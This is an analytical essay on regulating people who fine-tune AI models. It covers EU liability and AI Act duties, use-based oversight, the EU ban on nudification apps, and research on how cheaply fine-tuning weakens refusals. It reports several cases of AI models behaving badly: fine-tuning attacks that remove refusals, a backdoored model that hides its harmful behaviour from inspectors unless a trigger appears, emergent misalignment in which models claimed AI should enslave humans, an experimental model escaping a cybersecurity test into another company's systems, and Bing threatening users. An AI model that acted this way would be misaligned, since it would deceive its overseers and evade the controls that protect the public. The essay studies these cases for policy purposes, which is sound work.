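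The proposal also makes modifiers liable as manufacturers. EU countries have until December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market. Hacker and Holweg would use the same definition of "substantial" for the directive and the AI Act, so that a modifier that becomes a provider under the Act also becomes a manufacturer under the directive when it markets the model. The modifier would not be liable for defects outside the part it changed.

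The directive covers death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data, so a patient harmed by a missing drug dose could claim under it, but someone whom a fine-tuned chatbot falsely accused of a crime would have to rely on national law. Hacker and Holweg note that the original developer can also be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse.

They recognise that full provider duties are too much for many modifiers and suggest lighter ones. After a substantial change, the modifier would evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. After a minor one, it would do an internal scan and keep records. Small firms that customise ready-made models could follow a code of practice and fill in template documents. Their liability would stay the same, which is fair to the patient, because the firm's size doesn't change the injury. But a small firm may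 not have the money to pay for a serious harm, and an individual modifier almost certainly won't.

### Narrower duties for selected modifiers

Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and regulate later, and they would regulate far fewer people. In 2025, they found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

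Ideally, they argue, a modifier should have duties only if it has made the risk unacceptable, or is likely to have done so, and if regulating it as well as the original developer would meaningfully reduce that risk. Since a legislator can't easily write this into a rule, they suggest conditions that come close. The original model must be one that the law already covers. In addition, the modifier must either have significantly altered the safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or have other reasons to believe the risk may now be unacceptable. Those reasons could include:

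- a warning from the original developer about that kind of modification
- a large improvement on tasks from a high-risk field
- heavy use of compute, perhaps 10 per cent of the amount that brings an original model under the law

The law could exempt a modifier if the original developer had shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards.

A modifier that met the conditions would have to register with the authority and report which model it had changed, how, and what it planned to do with it. It would also have to show that the risk was still acceptable, or reduce the risk by adding safeguards or confining the model to a restricted environment. It could rely on the original developer's safety case if its changes had not materially affected the argument in it.

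Williams and colleagues combine several conditions because each has problems on its own. A company's size is a poor guide to the risk of its model. Thresholds for cost, compute or quantity of data miss modifiers who remove safeguards using little of each, and a modifier can stop just below them. A rule about the type of data would have to separate weapons-related biology from ordinary biology, which may not be possible. Improvement in the model's abilities is a better sign of danger, but nobody can measure it until the modified model exists.

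The conditions also leave gaps. The 70-billion-parameter model is below the compute threshold in Anthropic's framework, so if the law used that threshold, someone could remove the model's refusals without taking on any duty. Hacker and Holweg's test would apply to that person. Williams and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases because they want rules for modifiers to reinforce the rules for developers without covering more models. That is sensible if the threshold is in the right place.

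The word "knowingly" is a bigger problem. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that training on harmless, widely used datasets can also weaken safeguards. The hospital-software firm could weaken them this way without realising it, and would have no duty unless something gave it reason to suspect a problem. This protects honest firms but also rewards firms that avoid checking. A short, standard test of refusals after every fine-tuning job would make it harder for firms to claim they didn't know.

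### Fine-tuning as the single point of control for content

A different proposal would regulate the fine-tuning stage, whoever carries it out. Its supporters use "fine-tuning" for all training after pre-training, including the original developer's safety training. The newsletter From the New World proposes that American policymakers apply all rules about AI content at the end of this stage, just before a product reaches users. Its *Towards a Sane Compromise on AI Part 3* argues that a single checkpoint would prevent agencies from issuing overlapping and contradictory rules. It blames that kind of overlap for the slow approval of solar panels and wind turbines in the United States.

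Ohm (2024) makes a more careful version of this case in *Focusing on Fine-Tuning*. To make a model polite through pre-training, a developer would have to find the rude passages among billions of documents, and would miss many while deleting harmless ones. When Google built the C4 dataset, it removed every page containing a word on a list of obscenities, and the deleted pages disproportionately concerned LGBTQ topics. In later training, a few thousand labelled examples of polite and rude language might be enough, or perhaps a few hundred. If the fix fails, the developer can try again, which it can't afford to do with pre-training.

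The case is persuasive for disputes about political slant, tone or defamation. From the New World cites the researcher David Rozado, who changed ChatGPT's political preferences for less than $300 of computing. If a court or legislature wants a chatbot to stop repeating a false claim about someone, a small correction near the end of development is more sensible than a new pre-training run. Ohm warns that such corrections can have unpredictable side effects, such as making the model worse at mathematics, so the developer would still have to test the whole model afterwards.

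However, the newsletter's list of content problems includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks alongside misinformation and discrimination, though these are different kinds of problem. If a chatbot is rude, the rude output is the harm, and training it to be polite fixes most of it. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, training it to refuse may leave the ability in the weights, where a later modifier can bring it out. An open-weight model also has no final round of fine-tuning at which to place a safety check. Someone who wants a weapon for private use doesn't need to distribute a product, so a check just before distribution would miss them.

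Ohm's own account of the limits supports this. He says that the most general capabilities come from pre-training, and he expects developers to keep correcting models and users to keep finding ways around the corrections indefinitely. Society can tolerate this when the corrections concern politeness, but a single workaround that helps someone build a biological weapon could be disastrous.

### Whether modifiers can and will comply

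The most practical objection is that there are too many modifiers, at least thousands, for any regulator to supervise. Williams and colleagues expect some small companies to leave the market if compliance is expensive, and others to ignore the rules because they think nobody will check. There may also be too few people who can write good safety cases, and too few officials to read them properly.

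Both proposals address this by leaving most modifiers alone. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write better dialogue for a game would normally fall outside Williams and colleagues' conditions, and would have to do little more under Hacker and Holweg's scheme than scan for risks and keep a record. Liability also needs no inspectors, because it applies only when somebody is harmed and makes a claim. But Williams and colleagues point out that claimants know much less than developers about how a model works, which makes carelessness hard to prove, and that this area of law changes slowly. Liability works best for ordinary injuries to people who can tell what happened to them.

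Modifiers don't need to know everything about the original model to judge what they have done to it, despite the objection that they know too little. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) reads the AI Act as requiring a modifier to document what it controls, such as its fine-tuning data, while relying on the original provider's documents for the rest. Hacker and Holweg's comparison doesn't require full knowledge either, since a firm can run the same questions through two models without knowing how either was trained.

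Modifiers may find it difficult to choose what to test for. The hospital-software firm will test discharge letters, but it has no particular reason to check whether its model now explains how to make a nerve agent. Williams and colleagues suggest that original developers should supply or recommend tests for modified models and warn modifiers about risky changes. With those tests, the firm could check for dangers outside its own field. Oversight of modifiers would then depend partly on duties for original developers, and this arrangement works badly if a developer publishes its weights and then loses interest.

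The hardest objection to answer is that some people will ignore any rule. Someone who removes a model's refusals to commit a crime will not register the modified model. A direct duty would at least let the regulator act without waiting for the original developer. Hacker and Holweg would also extend criminal liability to anyone in the supply chain who has violated a fundamental duty and whose system helps to commit a serious offence, such as fraud or making sexual images without consent. These measures could deter a business that sells such a model under its own name. They would do little about an anonymous person with downloaded weights and a rented chip, whom the authorities may never identify and who may already be planning a much more serious offence than failing to register.

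## The case for overseeing deployment and use

Someone who fine-tunes a model at home is hard to find, but many harmful uses of that model are easier to see. A company has to sell its product, and a fraudster has to contact victims. Supporters of use-based oversight would place legal duties on how models are sold and used, and mostly leave training alone.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023) made this case in reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. He argues that a model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns other numbers, so it can't hurt anybody until a person connects it to something or acts on its output. It is also a general tool, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that people will never misuse it. The law usually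 punishes whoever misuses such a tool and holds the maker liable only for negligence or for contributing directly to the harm.

Cheap fine-tuning strengthens the argument. Howard imagines an open model trained in the same way, on the same data, as a closed model that a regulator has approved. The open model still couldn't carry the same guarantee, because anyone could fine-tune it for a new task. A regulator that certified the 70-billion-parameter model in the cost example would be certifying weights that a $29 job can change. A regulator that examined the finished product would be checking the weights it runs on, including any fine-tuning.

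The argument has less force against a pre-release test in which the testers fine-tune the model themselves, as a hostile modifier would.

Howard has a stronger case when he says that harm depends on circumstances. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The same analysis can help an attacker or a victim, and safeguards inside a model often can't distinguish between the two.

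The incident also counts against Howard's claim that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". OpenAI was still testing this model, and a regulator had no product to examine. Howard could reply that a test is a kind of use, but oversight of use would then have to include what developers do with their own models before release, which is much closer to the view he was arguing against.

### Power in a few firms

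Howard's larger worry is that safety regulation would concentrate power. If nobody can make a general model safe, a regulator that insists on safety has to limit the public to a restricted service. The few companies holding the weights would still have the full model, which they could fine-tune, study and use to build better ones. Anyone who wanted to compete would have to spend perhaps $100 million on training, by his 2023 estimate, or get the weights through theft, bribery or blackmail. A licensing board would attract the same people because it would decide who may build the technology.

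This argument works better against licensing every general model than against Amodei's proposal, which would exempt the less capable ones. But if mandatory tests block the most capable open models, only a few companies will hold the weights of the most powerful models.

In Hall's September 2026 article, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offers a version of the same view. He doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models, and he objects to leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies. He has more evidence than Howard had. In 2023 the best open models were about as good as the cheaper, second-tier commercial ones. In August 2026, according to a Mozilla report Hall cites, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. This shows that models anyone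 can fine-tune are already in wide use, though usage on one marketplace doesn't measure ability. Stoica's point is a strong objection to restrictions in one country, but a weaker one to an international agreement.

Licensing weights in the United States might also raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing regime to include First Amendment protections. Rules on medical product sales or customer fraud would probably raise this problem less often.

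### Duties on the product and its user

Use-based oversight applies its strictest duties to high-risk uses. Howard gives medicine as an example and supports the rules for high-risk applications that the EU was then drafting. Under the AI Act, a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties for it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the original provider to help by handing over documents, describing known failures and giving access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is generous because a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to meet it.

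Under oversight of use, the hospital-software firm would check the discharge letters before a hospital relied on them. It would then keep checking a sample, because further fine-tuning or new instructions could introduce a fault later. If a letter left out a drug dose, the hospital would report it to a regulator, which could warn other hospitals using the same product. A patient who was harmed could sue. None of these steps requires anyone to know how much compute the firm used.

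Continued monitoring matters more if models keep learning while in use. CFG, which favours intervention before development, warns that such a model could change so much that its original safety tests no longer apply. It also cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users after its release. Both are good reasons to monitor products after release, even for someone who also wants earlier checks.

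Howard would also require anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, and some connections would need an audit first. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, similarly told Hall that "safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model." He was referring to the permissions an AI agent receives and whether it runs in an isolated computing environment. The deployer usually makes those decisions, and a bad one can make an unmodified model dangerous. Ghosh's point is sound, although Hugging Face distributes open models and so has an interest in moving attention away from them.

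### The EU ban on nudification apps

A nudification app turns an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude image. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had welcomed the plan but asked for legitimate uses to be protected. The final text does not prohibit cartoonish images, medical uses with the patient's consent, or clothes try-on apps that expose nothing intimate.

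The ban applies differently to providers and deployers. A provider may not put a system on the EU market if the system's purpose is to make this material. It also may not offer a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly make it "without requiring significant technical modification", unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the material, so producing it by accident is not a violation.

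| Situation | Result under the ban on non-consensual images |
|---|---|
| A website offers to undress people in uploaded photos | Forbidden, unless it reliably obtains the consent of the person shown |
| A general image generator does it on request and lacks adequate safeguards | Forbidden |
| A business gets round a generator's adequate safeguards to make such images | The business breaks the ban, and the provider must take reasonable corrective measures |
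| A developer fine-tunes an open-weight model for this purpose and offers it as an app | Forbidden, with the developer as provider |
| Someone publishes modified weights without an app | Unclear |
| Someone makes such images at home for private purposes | Probably outside the AI Act, though criminal law may apply |

None of these conditions depends on how the system got its ability. A site that sells fake nudes breaks the ban whether it runs an original model, a fine-tuned one or several models in sequence, so the regulator doesn't have to find out who changed the weights or compare them with the original. The regulation also leaves providers free to develop the ability to generate images, which is close to Howard's distinction between development and use.

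It doesn't cover only use, however, because the safeguards it suggests include cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse, as well as filters and abuse detection. A company whose general image generator undresses people on request can't defend itself by saying it only made a tool. Howard's exception for negligence might lead to the same result, but only after somebody had been hurt and had sued.

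Cheap fine-tuning makes the phrase "significant technical modification" hard to apply. The phrase protects a provider from being responsible for everything a stranger might do to its model, but the ban sets no threshold for "significant". Training a new adapter might qualify, but loading someone else's takes far less effort and might not. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

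Many tools can be misused without fine-tuning. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that a European watchdog had tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face. Seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, without any modification.

The legal position of people who publish model files is less certain. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, notes that the AI Act's usual exemption for open source does not apply to prohibited practices. In his reading, a developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model or makes a LoRA adapter to undress people counts as a provider, but distributing weights alone may not fall under the ban in the same way. The ban applies to AI systems, and a file of weights with no software around it isn't obviously a system. He also thinks the ban binds private individuals, which is doubtful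 because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

### The first days of enforcement

The biggest sellers were easy to find. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main protection appeared to be a box that users tick to confirm consent. Investigators uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test didn't prove a breach of the ban, because the person in the picture wasn't real, but investigators found no sign that the sites could protect a real person.

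At least two sites sent the photos to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. European authorities can act against a site without Alibaba's cooperation, which is an advantage of regulating use. But after they close one site, others can still use the model.

According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and individuals can complain or go directly to court. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, says the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms. A small site with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business.

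Some countries weren't ready to enforce the ban when it began. Austria had not named an authority to enforce it by that day, according to the country's green party, Grüne (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that only one leading site appeared to be down, and that site was governed by Estonian law. It quoted Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament, who compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". A few days is too soon to call the ban a failure, but a rule about use needs officials who can act quickly against sellers, including those abroad.

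Those officials can also press the companies that sellers depend on. The Commission has asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop these apps from spreading. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, would go further and give payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars duties of their own. They searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites and found 50, including 46 women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. They blame rules that apply only after the harm is done, rely on victims to report it and place the strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the material is on small sites. They also want the rules to cover misuse of open-weight models. The ban on apps addresses part of their complaint, since a regulator can act against the tool before a particular person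 becomes a victim.

### Harms too large to punish afterwards

Punishment after the fact offers little protection against someone who intends to kill thousands of people. The attacker may not expect to survive, no court can compensate the victims adequately, and a person working alone with downloaded weights may give no warning. CFG warns that some consequences could be irreversible. *Frontier AI Regulation* similarly objected that rules for particular sectors would probably leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed.

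Howard replies that a regulator can guard the physical means of harm. A model can help design a pathogen, but somebody still has to make it. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce something dangerous, he would secure the printers. He admits this would be a big job, but thinks it would be much smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers. Such controls have a major advantage when fine-tuning is cheap, because they work the same way whichever model the attacker used. A laboratory supplier can refuse a suspicious order without knowing anything about AI. The EU already applies this principle by checking buyers of chemicals that can be made into bombs.

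His comparison is too favourable to his own side, though, because testing a handful of developers before release is also a much smaller job than restricting the world's computers. He argues that any such regime would need surveillance of personal computers to be effective, since people could pool them to train a model, but a test can reduce the danger without catching every evader. He also argues that AI can't use vulnerable infrastructure it can't identify, so defenders should be able to find whatever needs protection. But defenders still have to fix the weaknesses they find, and an attacker needs only one supplier or machine that they have missed.

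Physical controls also don't help when the harm needs no special equipment. A cyberattack may need only a computer and a connection, and making a fake nude at home takes even less. Howard's confidence in gradual learning has also held up poorly. He wrote "We have time" and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 per cent, but three years later an experimental model broke into another company's systems during a test.

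Use-based oversight is strongest for consumer products and medical advice. A known company sells the product, a regulator can test it in the setting where people use it, and one bad result can prompt a correction before many more people are harmed. Medical products still need checks before they reach patients, because compensation doesn't make an injury acceptable. Those checks should apply to the product rather than the general model, since the same model may be safe for drafting letters and unsafe for choosing doses.

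Nudification is a harder case. The sellers are visible and the law can stop them, but a victim can't fully undo the harm, and private use mostly stays hidden until someone shares an image. For mass-casualty weapons, oversight of use is weak without strong physical controls, and even those controls would have to work the first time someone tried to get past them.

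## How little fine-tuning it takes to weaken safeguards

In tests since 2023, researchers have found that cheap fine-tuning often weakens a language model's refusals, sometimes when the person doing it did not intend this. A check before release may therefore not describe many of the models people end up using, which is a reason to oversee others besides the original developer.

### Ten examples for less than $0.20

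The best-known early experiments are by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the latter through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven kinds of use the two companies prohibited. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers counted how many answers got a 5.

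The original GPT-3.5 Turbo gave responses rated 5, the most harmful score, to 1.8 per cent of the requests. After training on ten harmful examples, it did so for 88.8 per cent. Llama's rate rose from 0.3 to 50 per cent with ten examples and to 80 per cent with a hundred. OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for the ten-example job, and its checks on training data did not block the job. Another set of ten examples, none openly harmful, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 87.3 per cent and passed every filter the researchers tried.

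These jobs use almost no compute. At 500 tokens per example, five passes over ten examples come to 25,000 tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 25,000, or about 10^15 FLOP, which one H100 could finish in about three seconds. Meta pre-trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, so the job would need to be roughly 27 million times larger to reach the European Commission's criterion of one-third of the original training compute.

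Qi and colleagues also trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of harmless, ordinary instructions with helpful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent after Alpaca and from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent after Dolly. Llama's rose from under 1 per cent to 16.1 and 12.1 per cent. These increases were much smaller than those caused by the harmful examples, but a business using such data would have had no reason to expect it to weaken the model's safeguards.

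### Later experiments on newer models

Both of those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have the same weakness. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that training on a single prompt weakened the safeguards of 15 models.

The most thorough recent test of whether fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safeguards is by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models, 120 of them using LoRA on 1,600 examples each. At 500 tokens an example, one such run would cost about 35 cents at Tinker's rate for Qwen3-8B, one of the models they tested. They gave every version 288 harmful requests and had another AI model judge whether it complied. In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. The LoRA results were as follows.

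| Model | Compliance before fine-tuning | Versions that rose by 10 points or more | Compliance in those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13–36% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11–22% |
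| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |

For the other 18 versions, the researchers trained every weight of Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B on general or programming instructions. All 18 rose by more than 10 points, to between 41 and 84 per cent.

The type of data made a large difference. Across the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 of 21, and a collection of programming instructions in 15 of 21. Training on school maths problems or medical exam questions mostly did not weaken refusals, although the maths problems raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 points. When asked how to rob a bank, Llama-3.1-8B still refused after the maths training but started listing steps after training on Alpaca.

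Chance also affected the results. Cao and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random seed. The three results typically differed by 5 points and once by 26. Someone who repeats a fine-tuning job with the same settings can't assume that the new model is as safe as the old one.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without doing as much damage to its other abilities. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless training raised one audio model's compliance with harmful requests by 53 points, while its score on a reasoning test fell by about 5. A developer who checked only whether the model still worked would probably have been satisfied with it.

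None of the models Cao and colleagues tested had more than 32 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In their tests, the larger Qwen models lost less safety than the smallest one. However, the larger model lost more in *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese-language test of medical safety in which higher scores are safer. A medical version of Qwen3-8B scored 4.50, compared with 5.60 for the original, and a medical version of Qwen3-32B scored 4.85, compared with 6.40.

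Medical fine-tuning doesn't always weaken safeguards. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that three medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe than the models they came from, while UltraMedical was safer. The hospital-software firm might therefore get either result from fine-tuning on its clinical notes, and it would have to test the model to find out which.

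### Modified models from Hugging Face

Fine-tuned models that people publish may differ from those that researchers make for an experiment. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested published ones. They began with four popular open-weight models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, which had about 2,700 labelled derivatives on Hugging Face. A keyword filter cut the list to about 1,300, and an AI model scored how well the makers had documented each one. The researchers then picked a varied set by hand from the top. Their main comparison covered eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B. The sample was not random, and it deliberately included some models that their makers had set out to make unsafe.

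Han and Takahashi ran fifteen public benchmarks, five of which measured safety in the sense used here. For each of the five, they took the percentage of harmful prompts on which a majority of three AI judges found the model's behavior unsafe, and subtracted it from 100. The safety score is the average of the five results.

The Llama group averaged 50.9 on safety, 4.9 points below the original, while the Qwen group averaged 0.7 points above its original. Individual results varied widely, from a loss of 17.5 points to a gain of 6.2 in the Llama group, and from a loss of 13.5 to a gain of 18.5 in the Qwen group. The Qwen model that gained 18.5 points on safety did 29.7 points worse on harmless requests because it refused far more of them.

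The Llama average overstates the effect of fine-tuning. Of the eight models, the one with the largest loss is Llama-3.2-1B as it was before Meta trained it to follow instructions, so it isn't a modified version of the safer model. The other seven lost an average of 3.1 points, with a median loss of 2.

The individual scores are also odd. A model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points, while one apparently trained to call other software lost 5.7. Perhaps the original model had little safety to lose, since it behaved unsafely on about 44 per cent of the prompts. The judges were also unanimous on only 22 per cent of the answers they labelled, so small differences are weak evidence.

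Han and Takahashi also tested four derivatives of each of two larger models. On average, the Llama-3.1-8B derivatives were 1.4 points safer than the original, and the Qwen3.5-27B derivatives were 2.3 points less safe. Published derivatives thus seem to vary widely in safety and to lose less of it on average than the models in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. A model's description on Hugging Face was also a poor guide to its scores, which makes it harder for a firm to choose a safe model to download.

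### Why refusals are easy to lose

One explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of what the model learned. *SafeTune* (2026) summarises research that locates safety in a small subspace of the weights, which training on a new task overwrites. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) adds findings that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that opens with "I can't" will usually go on to refuse, so a small change in the odds of those opening words can change the whole answer. Fine-tuned models may also drift back towards their pre-trained behaviour, because pre-training used far more data than safety training did.

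Cao and colleagues have good evidence for part of this. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probe worked as well in every version as it had in the original model, even in one that complied with 92 per cent of harmful requests. It did worse at the last token before the answer began. In versions with weakened refusals, it typically missed 39 per cent of harmful requests there, compared with at most 3 per cent at the last word of the request. The more a model's compliance had risen, the worse the probe did at that later token.

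The fine-tuned model therefore still contains the information that a request is harmful, but that information affects its answers less. Although the probe can't show whether the model uses this information, the result is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning makes a model forget which requests are harmful.

To explain why fine-tuning on Alpaca damages safeguards more than fine-tuning on maths problems, researchers have looked at how closely the new data resembles the data used in safety training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, researchers gave the same base model different versions of safety training, one with examples that resembled the later fine-tuning data and another with examples that did not. After fine-tuning, the harmfulness rate was up to 10.33 percentage points higher when the two datasets were similar. The researchers suggest that safety training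 on a narrow range of examples is easier to disrupt with more examples of the same kind.

That would fit the difference between general instructions and maths, since safety training also consists largely of requests and answers in ordinary language. But 10 points is much less than many of the increases in the table, so similarity can't be the only cause. *SafeTune* also cites a finding that changes affecting safety can't be cleanly separated in the weights from those affecting ability. If that is right, the damage may be harder to isolate than the idea of a small "safety part" implies.

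### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so that it helps people who ask for something harmful. It can also make a model behave badly towards people who ask for nothing harmful. Researchers reported this second effect in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. The journal version of their work, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), describes training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. When the researchers then asked it questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. After fine-tuning, the rate was about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

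Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content.

Other researchers have found the effect with other training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced it in GPT-4o and also produced it by training on incorrect advice, with subtle errors having slightly more effect than obvious ones. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8 per cent after narrow training in medicine, 34.5 per cent in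 finance and 27.3 per cent in sport.

These figures probably make the problem look more common than it is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the eight questions behind the 20 per cent figure were chosen because they showed interesting behaviour, and that a set of 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6 per cent. They repeated the insecure-code experiment with 240 new prompts. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of twelve open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both runs. Three more, including Llama-3.1-70B, showed it in one run, and the other seven, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, did not show it in either.

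Part of the measured effect may have little to do with bad intent. *Position* (2026) reports that training on strange but harmless tastes also made about 5 per cent of a model's coherent answers misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the rates change with the judge and cut-off researchers use, and that the cause is still disputed. Schreiber and Goldstein could usually avoid the problem by stopping training early, but Betley and colleagues doubt that this is enough.

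A few mistakes in the hospital-software firm's clinical notes are unlikely to make its model hostile to patients. Betley and colleagues cite later work in which at least 75 per cent of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. That exact figure may not hold for medical text, but a company would need a very bad dataset to produce the effect by accident. The risk seems greater for companies using the largest models, where the effect has been most consistent.

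### Deliberate removal and accidental loss

Many people remove safeguards on purpose. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, whose makers had removed the refusal behavior. At least 1,055 accounts produced them, and most published only one. The rate rose from about 89 models a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month after a new tool automated the work. The counts are approximate because they depend on an AI classifier and refer to repositories, but the growth is too large to be a counting error.

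Other users had repackaged each model an average of 2.4 times, usually in a compressed form that runs on an ordinary computer. Taking down the original therefore leaves these copies available. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, so they are the obvious place for Hugging Face to start if it wants to slow the spread, though copies also circulate on sites it doesn't control.

Removing refusals isn't always a sign of bad intent. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used these models, and classed 25 per cent of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Hugging Face needed a model that would analyse malicious code when it investigated the attack on its systems in 2026. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual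 abuse material.

People who accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it usually want to know. Testing the model on a standard set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning would reveal most of the lost refusals that Cao and colleagues found, at very little cost. They could then repair the model, add a filter or choose a different version. Clear guidance and a free test might fix much of this problem without inspectors.

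The same test does little to stop people from removing safeguards deliberately, because they already know the safeguards are gone. Someone who has to pass the test can also cheat. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2 per cent of harmful requests without the trigger and to 63.3 per cent of the same requests with it. An inspector who didn't know the trigger would have thought the model was nearly as safe as the original.

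A refusal test can also miss emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and that models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A modifier would also need to ask the model some ordinary questions and read the answers.

### Consequences for the three views

The evidence supports testing open-weight models with their refusals removed as part of overseeing the original developer. A developer that offers fine-tuning of a closed model has to test the tuned model as well as screen the training data, because harmless-looking examples can weaken safeguards nearly as much as harmful ones.

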